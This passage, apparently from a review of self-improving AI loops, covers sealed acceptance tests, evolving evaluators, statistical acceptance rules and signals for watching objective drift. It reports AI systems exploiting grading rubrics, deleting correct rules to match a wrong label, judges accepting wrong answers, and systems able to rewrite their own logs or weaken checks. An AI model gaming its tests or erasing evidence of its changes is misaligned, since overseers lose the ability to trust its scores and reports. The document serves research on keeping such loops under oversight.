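### What retention and secrecy contributed

SEAL beat the unprotected loop for all six models on Breakout, and Gemini-3-Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. But the number of proposals was not the same in every condition, so some of the gain could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which every condition had the same number. It included a self-written gate, which also kept the incumbent after a rejection but relied on the agent's own tests to decide. The final hidden scores were:

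| Model | Unprotected | Self-written gate | Sealed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The self-written gate gained 6.2 points, about 80% of the sealed test's 7.7-point gain. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but the unprotected programs then lost 6.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the self-written gate and 0.4 for the sealed test. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the incumbent when a candidate failed, which takes few resources and requires no hidden test. The sealed test added another 1.5 points, a small difference for a pilot with four models. In the larger comparison, which didn't match budgets, the self-written gate did much worse, and three of the five models that finished did no better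 with it than with no protection. It is hard to tell from these two results how much the sealed test adds to retention in general.

Retention helped less in a loop that revises a written manual for answering spatial questions from several camera views. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that its gate rejected 14 revisions with one model and 21 with another, all scoring below the accepted version. Held-out accuracy was only about one point higher with the gate than without it.

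An agent's tests of itself can also be more trustworthy if they compare it with its previous version. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights at night. Each trial runs the edited agent and the previous night's version on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and the results the agent receives label any difference within two standard errors as noise. The agent does the testing, but it cannot choose an easier comparison. One night it edited the wrong place, then made a change with the wrong sign, reversed it, and submitted the result only after five clear tests and a confirmation.

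To test whether secrecy helps, Guo and colleagues ran a version of SEAL in which the agent saw the numerical scores on the sealed test. Final performance was lower for five of the six models and equal for the sixth. The average across models was 21.5 with the scores hidden and 15.4 with them revealed. Much of the difference comes from one model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which averaged 35.1 with the scores hidden and 12.7 with them revealed, and its three runs with hidden scores varied enormously. Without it, the averages are 18.8 and 15.9. Revealing the scores helped none of the six models, so an operator has little reason to do it.

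In a longer Breakout run, the sealed test also wrongly accepted a candidate whose score on the hidden games rose from 12.7 to 14.2, although its true performance had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on its hidden games, and the program stayed at 13.8. A test with a small hidden sample can select the wrong candidate, and the loop then keeps that candidate until another scores well enough to replace it. The loop could have archived the older version, but it would still have needed a better test to determine which version to restore.

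On three other games, SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Two models stayed at −21 in Pong with or without SEAL. A sealed test can stop an agent from throwing away a good program, but is not much help when the agent hasn't found one.

### When a model filters its own training data

Self-assessment can also become uninformative when a model chooses what it trains on. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four small code models for five rounds on programs the models had written themselves. Some runs used unfiltered programs, some used programs selected by a fixed outside rule, such as whether they compiled, and others used programs the model selected by its own ratings. Every variant ended below its starting score on the two main benchmarks.

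Song and colleagues prove that a model's own filter can stop filtering altogether. Suppose the model writes program c with probability p(c) and accepts it with probability r(c). The next model then trains on programs in proportion to

p(c) × r(c)

If the model comes to rate everything it is likely to write equally, r(c) is constant across those outputs. The constant cancels when the proportions are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves p(c), as if there were no filter. In runs with a model called SantaCoder, the share of programs that passed one of its own filters rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while its score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, fell from 0.079 to 0.061.

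The theorem describes an extreme case, and the benchmark results don't show that outside filters were better in general. For three of the four models, one of the model's own filters gave the best final HumanEval+ score. With Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs the compile check selected ran without errors, compared with 32.0% of those the model selected. Yet the compile check led to a lower final HumanEval+ score (0.098 compared with 0.122), though it did better on another benchmark, MBPP+. Adding 5% of fresh, verified code did not help either, as the model then kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% with the outside filter alone.

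Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that an outside check is not enough if it measures the wrong thing, since a program can compile and still solve nothing. The filters also checked individual programs and never compared the new model with the old one. After just one round, SantaCoder scored lower than it had at the start under every filter, so a gate like SEAL with a good sealed test would probably have kept the original model.

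### Letting the tests improve too

Despite these failures, there is a serious case for letting tests change. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, argue that a fixed test eventually stalls the search, because once every candidate does well on it, the scores no longer show which is better. For work such as writing scientific papers, there may be no automatic test to begin with.

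Several systems therefore develop their criteria and their behaviour together, though they usually keep something fixed. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a model to write grading criteria for each question without human labels, but keeps the judge that applies the criteria frozen.

Double Ratchet evolves an agent's skills along with the metric that scores them. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the metric from small detectors, each for a particular fault, and trained it to agree with ten reference items. They audited it against further items kept out of the metric loop. On three kinds of task, the system achieved 88% to 110% of the held-out gain that the same loop achieved with true answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric became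 an empty check. The skills also evolved to exploit the rubric for written reports. An independent judge caught this, and a repaired detector then corrected it. Needing only ten items makes the approach practical for many operators, but so few items can represent only a few of the ways a report might be bad.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The most developed system of this kind takes its name from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that evolves agents and their evaluators in one archive. It controls the changes by dividing the search into epochs:

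1. During an epoch, the current evaluator stays frozen and scores every agent that depends on it. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to the evaluator.
2. At the end of the epoch, the system tests the evaluator and its challengers on an anchor. This is a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. A challenger takes over only if its cautious score on the anchor is higher. A tie keeps the incumbent.
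4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents as it needs them.

The cautious score is a low estimate of accuracy, so luck on a few examples is less likely to decide the outcome. In the main runs it was the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A challenger right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 0.64, and an incumbent right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73, so the incumbent stays.

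Erasing old scores prevents the search from ranking agents by a mixture of two standards. In a control run that kept them, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking. The gaps between replacements also grow, typically doubling each time, so that rescoring doesn't use up the whole budget.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's coding agent, guided by the benchmark's tests and an evolving code reviewer, solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks. An agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation solved 75.0%. This is good evidence for using an evolving evaluator as a supplement to tests, because the gain held on executable tests that the search never saw.

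The results on scientific papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by a writer from the fixed search. The gap remains, at 43.7% and 25.7%, without the one reviewer that came from the Red Queen system itself. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so they don't share a standard. No human reviewed the papers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model judges can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement, and a panel of models can't rule that out.

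On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, slightly above a hand-built system's 4.07, but it earned full marks on fewer proofs. Without the evolved grader on the panel, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08.

An evolving test can also correct a fault that a fixed one would preserve. A reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. The Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded that reviewer's successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and matched 80% of the human decisions, though it was less accurate overall than the reviewer from the fixed search.

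### What should stay fixed

The evidence favours letting some tests evolve, but not all of them. Double Ratchet and the Red Queen system both rely on examples that the search can't change, and in the Red Queen system it can't change the scoring code either. Their evaluators can get better at applying a standard that people have supplied. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits the evaluators to what those examples can measure. They would like to add richer objectives and use the fixed examples only as a guardrail. That could let the evaluators measure more, but it would also give more influence to criteria that nobody has checked against known answers.

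An anchor also becomes less reliable with use, because each new evaluator is chosen for scoring best on it. The Red Queen system limits this by replacing evaluators rarely and by keeping a further set of examples out of the search. Its results so far come from fairly short searches, so it is unknown how reliable an anchor remains after hundreds of replacements.

For most loops, it is reasonable to let the agent write and revise tests for finding faults, and perhaps for guiding the search, but to base the decision to accept a change on a sealed test that people control. Replacing an evaluator should require the same approval as granting wider permissions. It also makes scores from before and after the replacement hard to compare unless someone rescores old work.

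The sealed test will need corrections and fresh examples. In one of Wahi's loops, the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label in the reference answers. People should check the sealed test regularly and be able to replace it through a route the system cannot use.

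## Deciding which changes to accept over many rounds

An acceptance rule that is fairly safe for a single change can be unsafe when a loop applies it hundreds of times. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of harmful changes, and the loop proposes 50 harmful changes during a run. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, it rejects all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At least one therefore gets through with probability 99.5%, and on average five do. To keep the chance of any false accept below 5%, the verifier could let through only about 0.1% of harmful changes. (These figures, and those for slack below, are illustrations and don't come from a real loop.)

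Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes, which changes the calculation. Suppose the 50 harmful changes fall into ten families of five, and the verifier always gives the same verdict within a family. The chance of at least one false accept drops to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but the average number of false accepts is still five because each mistake lets in a whole family. The 0.1% target stays the same, because the chance of at least one false accept cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, however the errors are related.

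It is hard to show that a verifier is this reliable. Establishing a rate of 5% required 59 bad attempts, and by the same reasoning a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000, all independent and all rejected. The rate may also rise during a run, as the proposer learns from rejections or tries again. In Lu's example, a bad candidate with a 25% chance of passing a noisy check has a 58% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries.

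Changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that a growing collection of learned skills can make it harder for a system to retrieve the right one.

### Small permitted losses

Many acceptance rules, including the sealed gate of Guo and colleagues, let a candidate score slightly below the incumbent. If each version may score 5% worse than the last, twenty accepted changes can reduce the system's score to 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its starting value without breaking the rule. A loop that also finds real improvements would usually do much better than this worst case.

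Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software that updates automatically. They judged each simulated version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update had to improve one measure and could worsen the other by up to five percentage points.

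In one simulation, each proposed update made the software 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under a policy that compared candidates only with the latest approved version, the software ended up clearly worse than the original on both measures.

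An obvious remedy is to test each candidate against a frozen ancestor as well, such as the original version. If each candidate must also reach 95% of the original's score, the system can't fall below that level, apart from errors in the test. But this doesn't protect later gains. A system that has improved its score from 50 to 80 could still fall to 47.5.

Feng and colleagues found this weakness too. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a long time and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A policy that compared candidates only with the original performed about as badly as one that approved everything.

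Their preferred policies compare each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. These policies controlled bio-creep in the first simulation and kept performance fairly steady in the second. However, they were slower to approve good updates, and in the second simulation the policy that compared candidates only with the latest approved version had the best average performance. An operator could save effort by comparing each candidate only with the original, the incumbent and the best earlier version. The best earlier score is probably inflated by luck, so that version needs a fresh test before it becomes the standard.

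### What a reused test gives away

All these comparisons need a test the loop hasn't adapted to, but a held-out test leaks a little information each time it is used, even if it returns only verdicts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds how fast the damage can grow.

Suppose the test has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly misleading about any candidate fixed in advance. After k accept-or-reject verdicts, the next candidate may depend on which of 2ᵏ possible sequences of verdicts came back. The test must be reliable for every candidate that could result, so the chance of a misleading result can be up to 2ᵏ times higher. After ten verdicts, the upper bound on that chance is about one in a thousand. After twenty, it is above one and no longer guarantees anything.

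This is a worst case, and an operator can offset it with a larger test. By a standard bound for independent pass-or-fail tasks, the operator needs about 140 extra tasks per verdict to keep the same guarantee of accuracy to within five percentage points. Less information leaks if one verdict is rare. A hundred verdicts with at most five acceptances can form about 79 million sequences, or roughly 2²⁶, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ when there is no limit on acceptances. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in their SparseValidate method. Another of their methods, Thresholdout, only confirms the score on the training data when it agrees with the hidden score, and adds random noise to its answer when the two disagree.

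According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a test set can support can grow exponentially with its size if the questions are fixed in advance. If each question depends on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to the size, or to the square of the size with methods such as Thresholdout.

In an extreme case described by Lu, a hidden test consists of one task drawn at random from 100, and each of 100 candidates can solve only one task, a different one for each. Any given candidate has a 1% chance of passing. If the loop tries all 100 against the same hidden task, one is certain to pass, even though the agent never sees the task and the passing candidate will solve only 1% of tasks in use. Drawing a new task for each candidate would keep every candidate's chance at 1%, though at least one of the 100 would still pass with probability 63%. Lu points out that the gate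 designed by Guo and colleagues reuses its hidden test, so showing that its decisions stay valid would require a separate argument.

Using a fresh test for every candidate solves the problem of reuse, but it requires many tasks. With 50 candidates and a total error limit of 5%, a standard bound requires about 5,500 fresh tasks per candidate, or about 276,000 in all, before a lead of five percentage points counts as good evidence. More efficient statistical tests need fewer tasks, but *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) notes that an agent rarely has a steady supply of fresh labelled data.

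A less demanding option is to freeze each candidate and then draw a new random sample from a large fixed pool of tasks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that such a sample gives valid evidence about performance on the pool, even if some tasks come up again. However, the loop may gradually overfit to the pool, and the sample gives no guarantee about performance on tasks outside it.

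### Betting on one candidate at a time

PACE is a statistical test that replaces the usual rule of keeping any candidate with a higher score. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The remaining tasks work like rounds of a betting game:

1. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate each time.
2. If the candidate succeeds where the incumbent fails, the stake grows by half. In the opposite case, it shrinks by half.
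3. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

The stake reaches 20 after eight wins in a row, or after ten wins and one loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the average stake never rises above 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the operator checks the result, so the loop can stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, repeated checking would raise the error rate.

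The guarantee covers each candidate separately. With 50 useless candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one is 92%. The guarantee also assumes that earlier results haven't biased the bets in the candidate's favour. ZayxShawn reused the same 40 problems for every candidate in its experiments and treats the effect of that reuse as an empirical question.

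In the experiments, a second model edited the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models, mostly to improve their answers to school mathematics problems. In one set, the researcher planted a harmful instruction so that each run contained one large improvement to find. Accepting every change that raised the score led to about three accepted changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on a separate set of 120 problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement in all five runs and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

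In another set there was no large gain to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from requiring solid evidence before accepting a change, while the betting mainly reduces the number of evaluations.

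PACE misses small gains. When the planted fault was milder, removing it was worth 18 points. PACE gained 14 of them and the usual rule gained all 18, although 17% of the changes the usual rule accepted were false. ZayxShawn suggests a larger test for such cases, but that would not help much because PACE's bets are so large. A candidate that wins 55% of the tasks where the two versions differ is a real improvement, but its stake tends to shrink, and PACE would accept it at most 16% of the time even with unlimited tasks. Smaller bets would suit small gains better.

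### One error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues limits the chance that the loop ever accepts a change that is no improvement. It replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence. The operator sets a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and the kth test receives the share

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

The first test may err with probability 2.5%, the tenth with 0.045% and the fiftieth with 0.002%. These probabilities never add up to more than δ, however long the loop runs. If the operator knows in advance that there will be 50 tests, each may err with probability 0.1%.

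If the score stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change is a true improvement in that score. Slack therefore can't compound. This depends on several conditions:

- The operator freezes the candidate before its test begins, and the test has to be valid given everything the loop has already learned.
- The system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.
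- Every test uses up its share, including failed and interrupted ones, and restarting the loop does not reset the count.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that earlier methods for controlling errors over a sequence of updates assume the data always come from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues also require a new argument if the distribution changes.

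They tested the method on a numerical problem small enough for them to know the true effect of each change. The system adjusted how finely it divided an interval when computing integrals, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds:

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false accept | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening test only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% limit per candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
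| Screening, then a 5% budget for the run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Proper confirmation clearly helped here, though it used about nine times the resources of screening. The budget for the whole run gave no benefit beyond that of the simpler limit per candidate. When the system had to meet a stricter accuracy standard, screening alone produced no false accepts, and all three rules ended at the same success rate.

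The budget reduced false accepts in a second, synthetic experiment, where at most 0.2% of runs had one, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% under the per-candidate limit. But nearly all the false accepts it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the runs ended with lower performance because the loop also rejected more good changes.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier. The loop accepted a candidate that scored 11.9 points better on the confirmation test. It rejected a second candidate that had scored 0.4 points better in development but no better on the confirmation test. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they aren't evidence about its error rate.

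### From a test score to performance in use

PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine protect against luck. If the verifier has a gap that a candidate exploits on every task, both methods will accept that candidate with great confidence. Lu's conditions for accepting a successor include an explicit allowance for a mismatch between the test and real use. The operator runs both versions on m fresh tasks, scored from 0 to 1, and accepts the candidate only if its average lead is greater than

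τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

Here τ is the smallest gain worth having, and b is the most by which the test could overstate the gain in use. The last term covers sampling error, with δ as the error limit for this candidate. (It is also the source of the 5,500 fresh tasks above, with τ and b set to zero.)

If a candidate's gain in use is τ or less, the rule guarantees that the chance of accepting it is at most δ. Over a run, the chance of accepting any such candidate is at most the sum of the δ values for each round, even if each candidate depends on earlier results. For these guarantees to hold, the operator has to fix the candidate and the number of tasks before seeing any results on those tasks, and the tasks must be independent of one another given the history of the loop.

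Lu reports no experiments with this rule on AI agents, but gives a computer-checked proof of the guarantee and illustrates it with exact calculations. If the limit is 5% and each of 16 tasks produces a clear winner, a candidate must win at least 13. An equally good candidate would do so only 1.1% of the time, so the rule is stricter than the limit requires.

The allowance b is the hardest part to supply because the test itself can't show how large it should be. In another of Lu's examples, the candidate is as much worse as it can be, but the test always shows the largest possible gain. Adding tasks only makes the wrong answer look more certain, and the rule is safe only if b covers the whole error.

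Past changes can roughly indicate how large the allowance should be. In the third round of Shi and colleagues' post-training campaign, the development score rose by nine points and the leaderboard score by one, so the allowance would have had to be at least eight points. An allowance that large would block most ordinary improvements, so an operator in that position would do better to improve the test.

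An accepted change may also alter the conditions in which the system works. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a shrinking error budget, like the one Wu and colleagues use, with a correction for the shift in conditions that each edit causes. According to Wu and colleagues, Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe.

### The cost of rejecting good changes

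A loop that rejects everything makes no false accepts, so an operator also has to ask how many good changes a rule turns away. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a candidate that does better than the incumbent in 55% of comparisons and worse in the other 45%, with at most 512 comparisons per test. The last column gives the highest chance any valid test could achieve under the same limits:

| Position in the run | Error allowed | Chance of acceptance, test used | Chance of acceptance, best possible test |
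|---|---|---|---|
| Any (5% limit per candidate) | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st test | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd test | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th test | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th test | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

By the fortieth test, the loop would almost never accept this improvement. Much of the decline comes from the cap on comparisons. By a formula Wu and colleagues give for a simple test, an 80% chance of accepting the same candidate requires about 2,000 comparisons on the first test, 3,300 on the tenth and 4,000 on the fortieth. So if the operator lets the tests grow, the number of comparisons needed per test rises quite slowly over a long run.

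The number of comparisons needed to confirm a gain scales with the inverse square of its size, so a gain one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many. Since the easy improvements tend to come first, a loop may eventually reach a point where the next improvement is too small to justify the evaluation needed to confirm it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources required for verification and evaluation limit how far reliable self-improvement can go.

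How strict the limit should be depends on how much harm a bad change does. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are good and 90 are bad. With the best possible tests in the table, a 5% limit accepts about seven good changes and up to 4.5 bad ones. The limit for the tenth test, applied to all 100, accepts about 1.5 good changes and almost no bad ones. In this example, the stricter rule is better if an average bad change does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an average good one does good. The looser rule may well be better for a prompt edit that could slightly lower accuracy, but the stricter one is clearly better for a change that could weaken a security check.

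Operators can also make a budget last longer. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, only confirmation tests use up the budget, so operators can first remove weak candidates with a screening test that takes little compute. They can also combine several small edits into one candidate, which makes the gain easier to detect. Feng and colleagues instead limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so the budget becomes available again as old tests leave the window. The loop can then keep accepting changes, but the limit no longer covers the whole run.

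## Watching for a change in what is being optimised

An acceptance rule judges one candidate at a time. It can pass every version in a lineage while the loop gradually turns towards something other than the intended objective. The proxy score won't reveal this, because a silent change doesn't lower it, so an operator has to collect other evidence over many versions. Five signals are useful:

| Signal | What to record | What it can reveal | What it misses | False alarms |
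|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between visible and sealed scores | Both scores for every accepted version | Gains that exist only on the test the loop can see | Errors that both tests share | Common in long searches, because selection alone opens a gap |
| Old and new versions scored on old and new tests | All four scores whenever a test or judge changes | How much of a gain comes from the new test | Faults that both tests share | Fairly rare with enough tasks |
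| Edits to tests, thresholds, logging, data selection and the updater | The exact change, its proposer and its approver | Causes that have not yet affected behaviour | Changes that no edit caused | Very common, because most edits are harmless |
| How the system earns its score | Actions, kinds of mistake and written reasoning | Shortcuts and exploits | Steps that leave no trace | Common, because better methods also look different |
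| Statistical drift in outputs | Distance from a frozen version's outputs | Unexpected change of many kinds | Small changes with large consequences | Common, because real improvements also change outputs |

The last column gives rough judgements because there are few measurements of false alarms in running loops. An operator can measure them by scoring an unchanged version repeatedly. Trace Evolution Bench, a benchmark described by Pu and colleagues, uses the same method to separate noise from real change. Suppose the operator scores an unchanged version 19 times and raises an alarm only when a new result exceeds all 19. Another run of the same version would then set off the alarm one time in 20. Checking five signals in each of 50 rounds would produce 12 or 13 false alarms on average, even if nothing had changed. A single alarm is therefore usually a reason to test more closely before doing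 anything drastic.

### The gap between visible and sealed scores

An operator should record the development score and the sealed score for every accepted version and watch how the gap between them changes. The size of the gap means little, because one test may be harder than the other. In Shi and colleagues' post-training campaign, for instance, the warning sign was a gap that opened suddenly in the third round.

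Few researchers publish a comparison between the loop's own scores and those from a separate test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies whose authors call their systems recursively self-improving. In 39 of them, the researchers also used a separate test to measure progress during the run, but only 10 reported both scores for the same rounds.

A gap can open between the development score and the sealed score even when the loop's aim hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when no proposal is any better than the original system, the test's errors are independent, and the loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current system. With 99 proposals, the loop accepts about four on average, and the reported gain is about 2.5 times the test's standard error. If the standard error is two points, the development score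 rises by about five points while the sealed score stays level on average, so the winner's curse alone could explain a five-point gap.

Real versions share tasks and behaviours, so their errors are correlated, and chance alone usually produces a smaller gap than it would if the errors were independent. An operator can estimate the gap to expect from chance by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, which leaves it nothing real to learn from. Only 17 of the 90 studies included such a control.

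The gap can also stay small when it should grow. Suppose a model judge gives higher scores to confident writing, and the loop produces more confident writing without improving anything else. The development score rises by six points. If the judge on the sealed test has the same bias at half the strength, the sealed score rises by three points and the gap is only three. If the bias is equally strong in both judges, both scores rise by six and there is no gap.

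Using a judge from another company doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while a hidden check against the correct answers showed no gain. Judges from other model families accepted the same kinds of wrong answer. Executable checks and fixed human labels suit the sealed test better because they are less likely to share a model's biases.

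Operators also have to keep the monitoring scores out of the selection loop. Pu and colleagues recommend using one set of tasks for development, another for acceptance and a third for reporting, and withholding the reporting results from the search for the whole run. They also advise running the reporting tests on disposable copies of the system. A copy deleted after the test can't carry a memory of it into the next round.

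### Why small changes escape notice

A drop of five percentage points can matter a great deal in use, but most test suites are too small to detect it. Suppose an old version solves 60% of tasks and a new one solves 55%, and the operator tests each on its own random sample. The standard formula for the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

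The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. With 200 tasks per version, the chance is only about 17%.

Gradual drift is even harder to detect. If ten accepted changes each cause a half-point drop, the operator would need about 150,000 tasks per version to detect any one of them. Comparing the latest version with a frozen copy from before the changes requires far fewer tasks, because the drops add up to five points.

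Giving both versions the same tasks also helps. Much of the noise in the unpaired comparison comes from one sample happening to be harder than the other, and a paired test removes it. What matters then is how often the two versions get different results on the same task. If d is the share of tasks on which they differ, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.05²))² / 0.05²

For the same five-point drop, this gives:

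| Only the old version succeeds | Only the new version succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 22% | 1,530 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 6% | 1% | 220 |

In the first row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so pairing has no benefit. One of the lower rows is more realistic, because successive versions of a system usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. Randomness in a language model's outputs reduces the benefit of pairing, since two runs can differ even when nothing has changed. Fixing the random seeds where possible, or averaging several runs per task, restores some of that benefit.

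Changes in the gap between visible and sealed scores are noisier than either score, because they combine the errors of both. An operator with a limited budget will probably learn more from a few large paired comparisons with an ancestor than from a small test after every round.

### Scoring both versions on both tests

When a loop changes its test, the scores before and after are no longer comparable. The remedy is to keep the old version and the old test in working order and run all four combinations. Suppose the reported score has risen from 60 to 72 after a change to both the agent and the test (these figures are invented):

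| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 71 |
| New version | 61 | 72 |

Both versions score 11 points higher on the new test than on the old one. On either test, the new version scores only one point higher than the old version, so 11 of the 12 points come from the change of test. The remaining point may be noise, since each score is based on 200 tasks and has a standard error of more than three points.

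The four scores don't always separate so neatly. Another loop might report the same rise from 60 to 72 with these results:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 62 |
| New version | 57 | 72 |

Here the new version scores ten points higher on the new test and three points lower on the old one. The two tests reward different things, and the system has optimised for the new one. This may be what people wanted if they replaced an outdated test. If the system proposed the new test itself, the same pattern is a serious warning.

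Rescoring cannot show which test is closer to the intended objective. Pu and colleagues suggest adding a protected reference, such as a set of human labels that the loop has never influenced, and checking which test agrees with it more often. Both tests may also share a fault, which only such a reference could reveal. The tasks should be fresh, because the new version was probably selected partly through luck on the new test.

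The Red Queen Gödel Machine rescores old agents after replacing an evaluator. This gives their scores on the new test, but showing how the standard has moved also requires running the new agents on the old evaluator. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests. Eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

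The main practical difficulty is that old judges stop working, for example when a provider updates or withdraws the hosted model a judge depends on. It is safer to run the four combinations while both judges are available, and to save the outputs and verdicts as well as the code.

### A record of every edit that affects the score

An operator can rescore after a test changes only if someone knows it changed. Operators therefore need a record of every edit to the loop's tests, acceptance thresholds, logging, data selection and updater. Each entry should contain the exact text before and after, the version that proposed the edit, the stated reason and the approver. Pu and colleagues also recommend keeping failed branches. Several attempts to loosen a threshold are worth knowing about even if all were rejected.

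Such a record can expose a bad change to data selection or the updater before it affects behaviour.

Reading a system's instructions can also help explain an effect that scores would miss. In the poisoned-benchmark experiment that Pu and colleagues cite, later versions inherited a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. A reviewer who read that instruction could have spotted the danger immediately.

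The stated reason is the least reliable part of an entry, as the harmless-looking comment on the Darwin Gödel Machine's removed markers showed.

A system that can edit its own log can erase evidence of a change in what it is optimising. Pu and colleagues describe two designs that guard against this. AHE, which evolves the code around a coding agent, keeps its verifier and tracing tool outside the part the loop can edit. L3M, a runtime for self-improving agents, requires someone other than the optimiser to control the specifications and evaluation criteria.

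In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the system wrote itself a performance tracker and kept notes on earlier versions, both of which it could rewrite. Zhang and colleagues separately logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and evaluation results. It can also be useful for overseers to compare a system's records with their own. If the sandbox records 40 commands and the agent's log contains 31, overseers should find out why nine are missing.

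An edit record cannot show changes that happen without an edit. For example, a provider may update a hosted model, the incoming data may shift, or the agent may start to exploit a gap that was always in the test.

Most entries will be false alarms, like the relocated check in Lu's example. Operators can screen such edits by running a fixed set of old candidates before and after each edit and checking whether any verdicts change. They can also read a fair number of the edits by hand. The AIDE² run produced about 12 rewrites a day, which one person could probably review.

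### How the system earns its score

Two versions can earn nearly the same score in very different ways. In one *Hyperagents* run, the system was improving an agent that predicts whether a conference will accept a research paper. Its notes on two versions contain these figures:

| Version | Correct overall | Papers it predicted as accepted | Correct on accepted papers | Correct on rejected papers |
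|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |

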